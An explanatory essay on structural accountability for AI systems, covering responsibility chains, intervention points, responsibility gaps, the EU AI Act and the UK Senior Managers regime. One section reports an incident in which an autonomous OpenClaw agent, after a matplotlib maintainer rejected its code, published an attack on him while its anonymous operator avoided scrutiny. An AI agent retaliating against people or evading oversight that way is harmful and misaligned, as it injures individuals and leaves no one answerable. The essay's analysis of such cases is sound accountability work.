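# Structural accountability for AI systems: responsibility chains, intervention points and access to human decision-makers

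## What accountability is and when it is built into an organisation

An organisation has structural accountability for its artificial intelligence (AI) systems when each system has named owners who can stop or change it, can be reached by the people it affects, and must answer for what it does. Organisations now use AI systems to rank job applicants, set insurance prices, select benefit claims for investigation and prepare many other decisions about people. Some of these decisions are wrong, so an organisation with structural accountability decides in advance who must explain a mistake, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. It builds this into roles, powers, channels and records so that getting an answer does not depend on the goodwill of individual staff.

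### The actor and the forum

"Accountability" is used loosely in debates about AI. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, found some scholars using it as a near synonym for moral justifiability, and others using it to mean little more than checking that an algorithm complies with existing law. Much of the writing on algorithms has borrowed a narrower definition from Bovens's study of European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers. The forum may be a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor may face consequences, depending on the forum's judgement.

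Bovens divides account-giving into three stages, informing, debating and judging, with consequences following the judgement. Suppose the treasurer of an amateur football club spends the changing-room fund on a mower. At the annual meeting she has to present the accounts and explain the purchase. Members ask whether the old mower could have lasted another season. They vote on whether to approve the accounts, and they may elect a different treasurer or insist on a second signature for large payments. Without any one of these elements, the arrangement is weaker. If the treasurer only pinned the accounts to a noticeboard, members would see the figures but have no chance to question her. If she were free to stay at home, her explanation would be voluntary. If the vote could change nothing, the meeting would be what Bovens calls "non-committal provision of information".

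Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to punish anyone, and partly because a forum may also approve or reward. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. The account comes after the fact, though a treasurer who expects to give one will probably spend more carefully beforehand.

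None of this depends on the treasurer's character. People also use "accountable" to praise someone who welcomes scrutiny and admits mistakes, and Lechterman treats this as a separate sense of the word, accountability as a virtue. The virtue is good to have in a colleague, but an organisation cannot count on it. The relationship that Bovens describes also works on people who are reluctant to answer for what they do.

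### What accountability is not

Being responsible for a task means having to do it. A bank's analyst may be responsible for retraining the credit model every month without ever having to justify a refused loan. Conversely, a person can be accountable for something that a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Lechterman traces this view to Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996).

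Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. The same bank might settle a discrimination claim without any manager explaining how the refusals came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay obscures other useful aspects of responsibility, such as answerability.

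Transparency means that information is available. A city can publish the code of its school-admissions algorithm and still have no official whom parents can question. Bovens regards openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an organisation can disclose information without any particular forum ever examining it.

Human oversight means that a person watches a system and can steer it. A nurse who can overrule a sepsis alarm oversees the alarm, but she is accountable for how she uses that power only if someone can later ask her why she did or did not overrule it. Bovens similarly separates control from accountability. Orders, budgets and financial incentives all direct behaviour, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to explain anything to a forum.

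### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to assign in a government department with hundreds of officials than in a football club with one treasurer. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The two usual answers were that the person at the top is responsible for everything or that everyone is responsible together. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person individually.

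His test, restated in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), has two parts. An individual is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Organisations give people excuses against both parts. The best known is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true, since officials are replaceable, but if it excused one official it would excuse all the others on the same ground, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to bring it about. Nor does ignorance excuse an executive if any competent person in the post would have expected that kind of mistake.

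Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarises her analysis, in which responsibility is spread across many people at four levels. No one person at a company is responsible for all the development decisions behind its software; separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of other people's code; finished programs depend on other programs; and hardware may also be at fault. She also described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and licence terms let companies own software without accepting liability for it.

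Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, adds more people to the chain of responsibility. In Cooper and colleagues' account, some people choose the data and turn a vague aim into a task that a computer can learn. Others select a type of model and train many versions, developers keep the version that scores best on a measure they picked, and another group monitors it in use. The starting point is often a model that a large technology company trained for general purposes. A bias might enter with the data and grow during selection, leaving a rejected applicant little hope of finding out whose choice caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think that people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

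Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful than Cooper and colleagues. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that in some combinations of people, systems and institutions no one can fill the actor's role, however hard everybody tries. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little human involvement). They found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In one public incident, an agent had operated under a made-up human identity and the person running it could not be identified. This is a single case, chosen because it was striking, so it cannot show how common such set-ups are. Nguyen and colleagues also disagree with Cooper and colleagues less than it seems, because they accept that accountability may become possible once someone changes the set-up.

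Bovens lists four strategies for a forum facing the problem of many hands. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids the search for individuals. It can call the head of the organisation to account and leave that person to deal with subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which is quick but usually unjust outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by his or her actual contribution. Bovens considers this last strategy the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to establish who contributed what. Thompson adds that even if the forum does this perfectly, the result may be unsatisfying, because the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults.

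Forums can also be too timid to assign blame. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to blame individuals in its 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

### The parts of a structure

Thompson proposes that an organisation, or whoever oversees it, designate particular people in advance to monitor how it works and to change it or recommend changes, instead of relying on a search for those responsible after something goes wrong. If the designated people neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even if the disaster was the work of many hands. They should be independent enough to resist pressure and should know the organisation well. Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, since overseers tend to get inside knowledge from friends in the organisation. He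 also concedes that his remedy, ironically, adds more hands, though with better-defined jobs.

Applied to a single AI system, this idea means having a system owner, a named person who answers for the system and has the power to change or withdraw it. Thompson went further and called for new offices specifically charged with oversight. He thought it insufficient to add oversight to an existing manager's job description. His demand seems excessive for a system that sorts incoming post, but fair for one that stops people's income.

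Structural accountability has three parts built around the owner. The first is the responsibility chain, the documented line of named people from the daily operation of the system up to the organisation's top decision-makers. A forum can use it to identify the actor. Inside the organisation, each manager in the chain answers to the person above as an actor and holds the person below to account as a forum.

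An intervention point is a moment or control designed to let an authorised person approve, alter, pause, stop or reverse what the system does. Without intervention points, some people in the responsibility chain can truthfully say that they could not have done otherwise, which excuses them under Thompson's test.

Human touchpoints are the places where a person with power over the system interacts with it. At some, reviewers who work for the organisation check outputs before or after they take effect. Others are contact points, channels through which an affected person reaches a human who can change a decision. An organisation with excellent reviewers may still lack contact points, because an actor can answer fully to one forum and not at all to another. Lechterman cites two political scientists who judged the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably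 unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a company can be unaccountable to its customers even if its AI team reports faithfully to the board every quarter.

The other parts of accountability depend on records and consequences. A forum cannot question a decision that nobody recorded, and an owner who faces no consequences for neglecting the system has no reason beyond conscience to look after it.

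Lechterman's central point is that even a complete accountability structure is limited, because accountability serves mainly to verify that people comply with standards and cannot supply the standards. For example, a benefits office could account fully for how it applied a rule even if the rule was cruel.

### Two benefits offices

Two hypothetical municipal benefits offices, Aldmere and Corven, have bought the same AI system. It reads housing-benefit claims and marks some for suspension, and a clerk sends the suspension letters. The offices' policy documents are identical. Each names the head of benefits as system owner, promises human oversight, gives a telephone number for complaints and requires an annual report to the town council. The offices differ only in who can switch the system off. Aldmere's head of benefits can do so on her own authority, while at Corven it takes a decision by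 the digital steering committee, which meets every five weeks.

One Monday morning an update makes the system treat seasonal wages as undeclared income, and each office starts sending 40 wrong suspension letters a day. Claimants ring, clerks log the calls, and by Tuesday evening both heads of benefits understand what has happened. Aldmere's head turns the system off after 80 letters, and her clerks go back to assessing claims by hand, which is the office's fallback. Corven's head writes an urgent and accurate memo, but the committee met the previous Friday and doesn't meet again until 25 working days after the update. By then a thousand letters have gone out.

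Both town councils ask for an explanation. At Aldmere, the owner tells the councillors what was done and when, and they can argue about whether Tuesday evening was soon enough. Corven's owner explains the fault just as well but adds that she had no power to stop it, which is true and, on Thompson's test, a good excuse. The committee members did have that power, but the policy does not name them, nobody has obliged them to explain anything, and each had only one vote. Corven's council therefore still has the problem of many hands, even though its policy names an owner.

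Corven has paper accountability, meaning roles and procedures that exist in writing but do not change what happens to the system or its decisions. Organisations easily end up with it, if only because naming someone in a policy is simpler than giving them power. The example is contrived, since real offices differ in more than one respect. A switch also would not have helped an owner who never looked at the complaints.

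### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The company that sold the system is its provider, and Aldmere and Corven are deployers. These terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. An organisation that builds a system for its own work is both. The claimants are affected persons, the people about whom a system makes or helps make decisions. The original list mentions "affected persons" only in its explanation of AI literacy and does not define the term.

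The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend use of a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk specified in the Act. In most cases, they must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

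These duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Annex III list includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A benefits system like Aldmere's would come under essential services. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

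Corven should be concerned by the word "authority" in Article 26, because its overseer lacks the authority that matters most. It may not be, however. According to the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Corven also has a chart, which is identical to Aldmere's.

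## Why accountability is said to come before deployment

As long as Corven's system worked, it made no practical difference that the head of benefits could not switch it off. On one view, though, Corven had already acted wrongly on the first day, by using the system when the person in charge of it could not stop it. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Deployed systems make errors that nobody foresaw.
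2. Ethical use requires someone to notice these errors, stop them, correct them and answer for them.
3. Each of these tasks needs a person with the information, the power and the duty to carry it out.
4. Organisations cannot reliably create such people after the harm has happened.

If all four premises are true, the accountability structure has to exist before the system goes into use. The second is a moral claim, which someone who judges a system only by its average results could reject. The other three are about how machines and organisations behave, so experience can count against them.

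Experience supports the first premise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but those results did not reveal that it was relying on snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

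### The responsibility gap

The third premise draws on the old idea that people are responsible only for what they control. According to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, control requires a person to know the facts surrounding an action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. With ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects candles to explode.

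A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to passenger traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thinks that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, and he calls the result a responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but he does not consider this realistic.

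The responsibility gap helps explain why accountable people have to be in place before deployment. After an accident, a company can still appoint someone to investigate, apologise and pay. But it cannot give that person the knowledge and choices that nobody had at the time, and blaming them anyway would be the injustice Matthias wants to avoid.

At full strength, however, Matthias's reasoning would also defeat the argument for building the structure early, because if nobody can have enough control over a learning machine, appointing an owner before deployment will not help either. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises several replies by other philosophers. Nyholm holds that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, much as they are for people they supervise. Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that if no machine or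 human is a fitting target for blame, the demand to blame someone is mistaken. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see this debate as a continuation of older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give to reactions such as resentment.

It helps to ask which kind of responsibility is missing. Danaher describes five gaps, taken from a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles. After a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to make the machine avoid harm, and nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility for it. Matthias's reasoning is most convincing about blame, but an accountability structure can assign duties and provide explanations even if it never identifies anyone to blame. Perhaps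 nobody deserves blame for the executive's lost half hour, but the building's manager could still have a duty to monitor waiting times and explain them to the tenants.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can keep control of an autonomous system without steering each of its actions, if the system and the organisation around it are designed to allow it. They call this meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions and regard both as necessary.

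The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system that meets the condition would behave differently if the morally relevant facts, or the reasons of the people behind it, were different. The wolf program fails because its answer depends on the snow rather than the animal. How reliably a system must respond depends on its setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

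The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately react to him or her because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the army's business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person has all of it.

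The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. A pilot can be in a similar position if a collision-avoidance system leaves her unable to prevent an accident. Responsibility may trace back to her, if she failed to check the system before relying on it, or to its designers, if they made it impossible to check. In each case, responsibility for the harm depends on what somebody could have done before it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore insist that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and not only someone to blame afterwards. This requirement is close to the fourth premise.

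The Corven case tests both conditions. The office suspends a claim because it thinks the claimant has concealed income. After the update, the system marks people with seasonal wages even if they have declared all their income, so it fails the tracking condition, as does Aldmere's identical system. The head of benefits at Corven understands the fault by Tuesday evening and knows that claimants will blame her for it. She meets the tracing condition as worded, but the wrong letters go out for another five weeks. The wording covers information and something close to duty but omits power, which appears only in the explanation that someone must be capable of taking active steps. An organisation that uses tracing as a test should add power to the wording.

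### Whether the checks have to be human

An automated check may notice and stop errors better than a person would. Matthias gives two examples in which human supervision is hopeless. A program that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building weighs too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow. Another program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies and is intended for remote areas without an experienced pathologist, and Matthias observes that it would not be needed if a pathologist could check every result.

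The argument requires a person with power over the system, not one who approves every output, so these examples do not undermine it. That person may well leave individual outputs to an automated check, for instance because it stops more bad actions than human approval does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar position on weapons. Some critics insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think control always requires this, although they doubt that current weapons and commanders meet their two conditions without it.

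The remote clinic has no pathologist, but it could still have a manager. She could not re-examine the cells, but she could record how many positive results a hospital later overturns and withdraw the program if there were too many. She could also explain the program's known bias toward false alarms. Its designers accepted more of them, despite the fear and expense they cause patients, to make the program very unlikely to miss a cancer. Patients can reasonably ask why people made that choice, and an automated check that applies the resulting threshold cannot be held accountable for it.

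Matthias thinks that statistics don't help decide who is responsible, because a low failure rate guarantees nothing about the next case. This is true of blame for a single wrong diagnosis, but the manager still has to justify her decision to keep using a program with that failure rate.

### Choices that people may be better off not making

Danaher questions whether it is always good for someone to take responsibility. He starts from what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and some wrong remains whichever one a person follows. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide who would get a ventilator when there were too few. Danaher says people cope by convincing themselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and bearing the psychological consequences. Handing it to a machine can be less of a psychological and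 moral burden than the alternatives, presumably because no colleague has to bear it instead. But people gain this relief only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the choice, so Danaher concludes that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He does not think most are, and he adds that some machines make tragic choices harder to bear.

Danaher directs his argument particularly at forward-looking responsibility, so he would give up some duties before the event as well as blame after it. A good reply is that a tragic choice is not an error. Suppose a program gives the last ventilator to a patient of 50 rather than one of 80, following a rule that the hospital has adopted. It may be a mercy that no doctor had to choose. But if the second patient was really 30 and the program had misread her date of birth, somebody has to notice the mistake and correct it before the program allocates the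 next ventilator. Only a person with access to the records can tell the two situations apart. The hospital can spare its doctors the choice and still appoint an owner for the program. Danaher also does not settle who should compensate the patient's family, since, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell notes, he tends to focus on moral responsibility more than on legal liability.

Corven could not use Danaher's argument in any case, because deciding whether to stop payments to someone who has declared her wages is not a tragic choice.

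### Accountability for a wrongful policy

A complete chain of named people can also carry out a wrongful policy. Lechterman points out that officials who faithfully obey a genocidal regime are in many respects highly accountable, as are software engineers who obey superiors seeking profit at any social cost. Meaningful human control does not rule out wrongdoing either. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it to gain an advantage, the weapon is responding to her reasons and the attack is traceable to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and call control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme claimed unlawful debts from welfare recipients even though ministers and senior officials were in charge of it.

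The objection is correct, but it does not defeat the argument, which claims only that unaccountable deployment is wrong and leaves open whether accountable deployment is right. Lechterman also thinks that accountability does some good where people disagree about the standards. When an office must document its decisions, its critics can use the records to find problems and propose better rules. People already agree on some fundamental rights, so a forum does not need a full theory of justice to condemn an obvious violation. How much this helps depends on the forum, because officials who answer only to the regime that gives them their orders will not hear this kind of criticism from it.

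### Deployments that nobody can answer for

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an organisation can want an accountable owner and still find the role impossible to fill. They chose their papers by screening 472 results from a database search on AI and unaccountability and following up citations. They also used interviews from a broader project of their own, with 13 technical specialists, seven legal specialists and seven people who study or manage AI in its social setting. The interviews added conditions missing from the papers, such as practitioners' ignorance of the standards meant to guide them. Each of their diagnostic questions tests for one condition under which accountability fails. One is whether human oversight can keep up with the system. Another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene, which Corven's head of benefits lacks.

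The answers for OpenClaw come from its documentation, a security analysis and an account of an incident in February 2026. The incident involved matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, explains in a passage quoted by Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers therefore required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change that, according to Willison (2026), addressed a potential minor performance improvement. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

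Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The attack was about 1,100 words long and appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. The operator later came forward anonymously and described giving the agent very little guidance, typically in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted autonomously at 75%, that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had pretended to be an agent at 5%.

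Several of the 17 conditions that Nguyen and colleagues detected concern OpenClaw's development and licensing. It had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaimed all liability, and nobody could turn off its agents centrally. The three conditions they did not detect were excessive deference to the system, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure. They caution that these may still exist, since they relied on only three public sources.

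The total of 17 somewhat overstates the difficulty. Two of the questions are whether the AI system could bear accountability as a human being does and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. On Nguyen and colleagues' view of AI, the answer to both would be no for any current system, including Aldmere's. This is a problem only for someone who wants to hold the machine to account, and the argument for accountability before deployment is about holding a person to account. The matplotlib incident did involve a person, the operator, who could have stopped the agent at any time. But the operator did not check the agent's posts before they appeared and had no recognised duty to anyone, and Shambaugh had no way of finding out who the operator was.

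That same month, Shambaugh also had a complaint against the news site Ars Technica, which had attributed AI-generated quotations to him in its coverage of the incident. As he recounts on The Shamblog, the site retracted the article and issued a statement, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers left more than 1,300 comments, and they knew whom to complain about. The site already had a named reporter, editors and a reputation to lose, while Shambaugh had to publish an appeal for the agent's operator to come forward. This contrast is what the fourth premise predicts, though two cases prove little.

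Nguyen and colleagues' result does not refute the argument for accountability before deployment. The argument is that a system should not go into use without people who can answer for it. If an arrangement of people and software makes this impossible, the argument implies that nobody should deploy the system in that arrangement. Refuting it would require showing that the deployment was ethical anyway, which would be difficult to show for an agent that offered a small improvement to a charting library. Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest restricting deployment where accountability is impossible in principle, or making a human liable regardless of fault.

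Refusing one arrangement for running an agent is a much smaller step than banning the technology. A ban would face Matthias's objection that people cannot realistically do without learning machines. Lechterman also warns that banning AI from whole fields would sacrifice large benefits, and mentions the 36,000 people who die on American roads each year, many of whom autonomous vehicles might save. An operator refused one arrangement could still run the same agent under a real name, read its posts before publication and agree to answer complaints. The matplotlib maintainers had already adopted a rule of this kind for code, but no such rule applied to the blog where the agent did its harm.

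### Necessary, sufficient or useful

People who say that accountability comes first may mean that it is necessary for ethical deployment, that it is sufficient, or only that it is useful. It is not sufficient, since an accountable organisation can pursue an unethical aim. The four premises support the claim that it is necessary, most strongly where an unnoticed error can deprive someone of income or damage their health. A program that composes music, which Lechterman gives as an example of a low-risk use, has less potential for harm and needs only a very light accountability structure.

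The weaker claim, that accountability is useful, means that a good structure tends to reduce harm but an organisation may do without one if the benefits are large enough. People who hold this view and people who think accountability necessary will agree about Corven, where transferring the power to switch off the system would have had almost no downside. They will disagree if a program can find cancers that nobody else would find and no one could be its owner. Such cases are probably rare, because a manager is much easier to find than a pathologist. Evidence about how well accountability structures work will not settle them, because the disagreement is about the second premise, that patients are owed someone who will answer for the errors, even if some cancers go undetected as a result.

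## The chain of responsibility inside one organisation

Most organisations can find someone to own an AI system. It is harder to connect that person to the staff who see the system go wrong and to the board that decides how much to spend on fixing it. If nobody settles these connections in advance, people have to guess who should answer for a failure. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

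### Building the chain

Assigning responsibility starts with an inventory of the organisation's systems, because managers cannot give a system an owner if they do not know it exists. A useful entry records what the system does, whom it affects, which version is running, who supplied it and who owns it. Since 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has expected those that use their own models to calculate their capital needs to keep such an inventory. It also expects them to make one senior manager responsible for model risk as a whole.

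Each system needs a single owner, because two owners can each reasonably assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The owner should usually come from the part of the business that uses the system. A head of lending can decide to do without a credit model, whereas a data scientist can only repair it. But the head of lending has targets to meet and may not want to hear that the model is faulty, so somebody outside her department has to check it.

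The next link in the chain is decision rights, the written rules about who may approve, change, stop and restart the system. Approval should cover the system's objective as well as its accuracy. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials who review outputs step in too late, because the designers have already decided which goals the system pursues and how it trades them off. His main example is a hypothetical city, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. The choice of objective clearly matters in lending, where a model that predicts profit will favour different customers from one that predicts missed payments.

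Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score applications for personal loans. Its decision rights might look like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model and its objective | Head of personal lending (the owner), once the validation team agrees in writing | The model stays out of use |
| Change the score needed for a loan | Owner | The old score stays |
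| Install a new version | Owner, after a fresh validation | The current version stays |
| Stop the model | Owner, her deputy or the duty manager | After one working day, the chief risk officer must decide |
| Restart the model | Chief risk officer, at the owner's request | Staff assess loans by hand |
| Keep using the model despite a known fault | Chief risk officer, who must tell the board's risk committee | The model stops |

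The right-hand column matters because an organisation that fails to decide usually carries on as before. Corven's letters kept going out for five weeks because the committee had not met. At the bank, a known fault stops the model unless a senior person accepts the fault and tells the board. More people can stop the model than can restart it, because an unnecessary stop slows lending for a few days, while a hasty restart could repeat the harm. A bank might choose differently for a system that clears payments, because every hour of stoppage also hurts customers.

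Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority under a rule fixed in advance. For example, the bank's supplier of address data might change its format, causing the model to refuse people who have recently moved house. An analyst notices that refusals have risen by a third in a week. If her instructions are to "raise significant concerns with management", she has to judge whether a third is significant, and she may prefer to wait for another week's figures. A better rule sets a threshold and deadlines. Any weekly rise above a fifth is reported to the owner the same day, and by the following evening the owner must stop the model or write down why she has not. If she does neither, the warning goes to the chief risk officer automatically. The analyst then does not need courage to report the problem, and if the owner keeps the model running, a forum can question her about her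 written reason.

Chains also break when people leave. An inventory that nobody maintains may still list an owner who has left the bank. The outgoing owner should therefore give her successor a list of known faults, open complaints and recent decisions, and the successor should accept the role in writing. A deputy covers illness and holidays. Replacing the model requires similar care, because the bank approved only the old version. Corven's trouble began with an update. If every update had needed approval, somebody would at least have had a reason to test that one on seasonal workers.

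At the top of the chain, one board member answers for all the organisation's AI systems. This person cannot follow every model but can ask which faults the managers have accepted, which warnings reached the chief risk officer and how long each took to get there. The board member can also protect funding. The bank's fallback needs trained staff who can assess loans by hand, and an owner several levels down may be unable to keep them if the finance department wants to cut their posts.

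### Why a completed RACI matrix can fail

Many organisations record roles in a RACI matrix, a grid with tasks down the side and people or teams along the top. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it). The usual rule is exactly one accountable person or team per task.

Corven could easily have completed such a matrix. For the task of monitoring the system, its clerks would have an R, the head of benefits an A, the supplier a C and the town council an I. The head of benefits would still have been unable to stop the letters, because an A gives someone a duty to answer but no power to act, and no budget, password or permission to overrule a colleague.

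The choice of tasks can hide the problem, because people tend to list planned work, such as testing and annual reporting, and may forget a row for an emergency stop. If Corven had added one, it would have had to put the A beside a committee that rarely meets, and somebody might have objected. If an owner must consult the legal department, the press office and the supplier before she stops a system, any of them can delay her by not replying. A matrix is more useful if it also shows what each accountable person can do without asking anyone, and how long the people with a C have to respond.

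### The Senior Managers regime

British financial law goes further than most in tying responsibilities to named people. The government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Senior managers normally need a regulator's approval before starting work. Each has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they answer for, and the firm keeps a responsibilities map showing how all the senior roles fit together. Gaps and overlaps are easier to spot on the map than in separate job descriptions.

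Under the duty of responsibility, when a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Reasonable steps are those one could expect of a person in that post. The regulator has to prove the failure. An earlier plan would have made managers prove that they had acted properly, but parliament dropped it in 2016. The reasonable-steps test resembles Thompson's test for executives who plead ignorance. For the bank's credit model, reasonable steps might include reading the validation report and acting on the analyst's warning.

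Technology failures can lead to personal penalties under the regime. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly. He had a defined area of responsibility, so nobody had to work out afterwards who should have supervised the supplier.

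There is much less evidence about whether the regime improves behaviour in general. The PRA's 2020 evaluation relied largely on what firms and supervisors reported. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) draws on 58 consultation responses, many of them from banks, insurers and trade associations. Most supported looser rules. Some said the annual certificates that firms issue to staff below senior level had become a formality. Others complained of having to revise statements of responsibilities for temporary cover or small changes in reporting lines. A few warned that without legal requirements firms might blur who is responsible for what. Firms also reported that the threat of individual accountability deters some foreign candidates, particularly Americans. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the industry sees the regime as broadly effective but unnecessarily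 burdensome. Firms know what the paperwork costs them, but they would also benefit from lighter rules, and these opinions don't show how many customers the regime has protected.

The government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's burden. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to *PS26/6* (2026), a policy statement from the Financial Conduct Authority. They cover statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and the 12-week rule, which lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager without approval. The Treasury also plans to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities, leaving them to the regulators' rules, and to let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Both changes need an act of parliament. People appointed in this way would have the same duties as other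 senior managers, so the reform mainly changes the paperwork.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as testing, data, risk management and incident reporting. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all these matters. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17, including the accountability requirement, by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

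Deployers have a narrower duty. Article 26 requires competent overseers with authority, but not an equivalent framework that extends to top management. A benefits office could comply by appointing one capable clerk who can overrule the system. If hundreds of claimants had the same problem, the clerk could correct their cases one at a time but might have no route to the person who could withdraw the system. The authority that Article 26 requires should arguably extend to such problems, but an office that wants a full chain of responsibility will have to set up more than the article describes.

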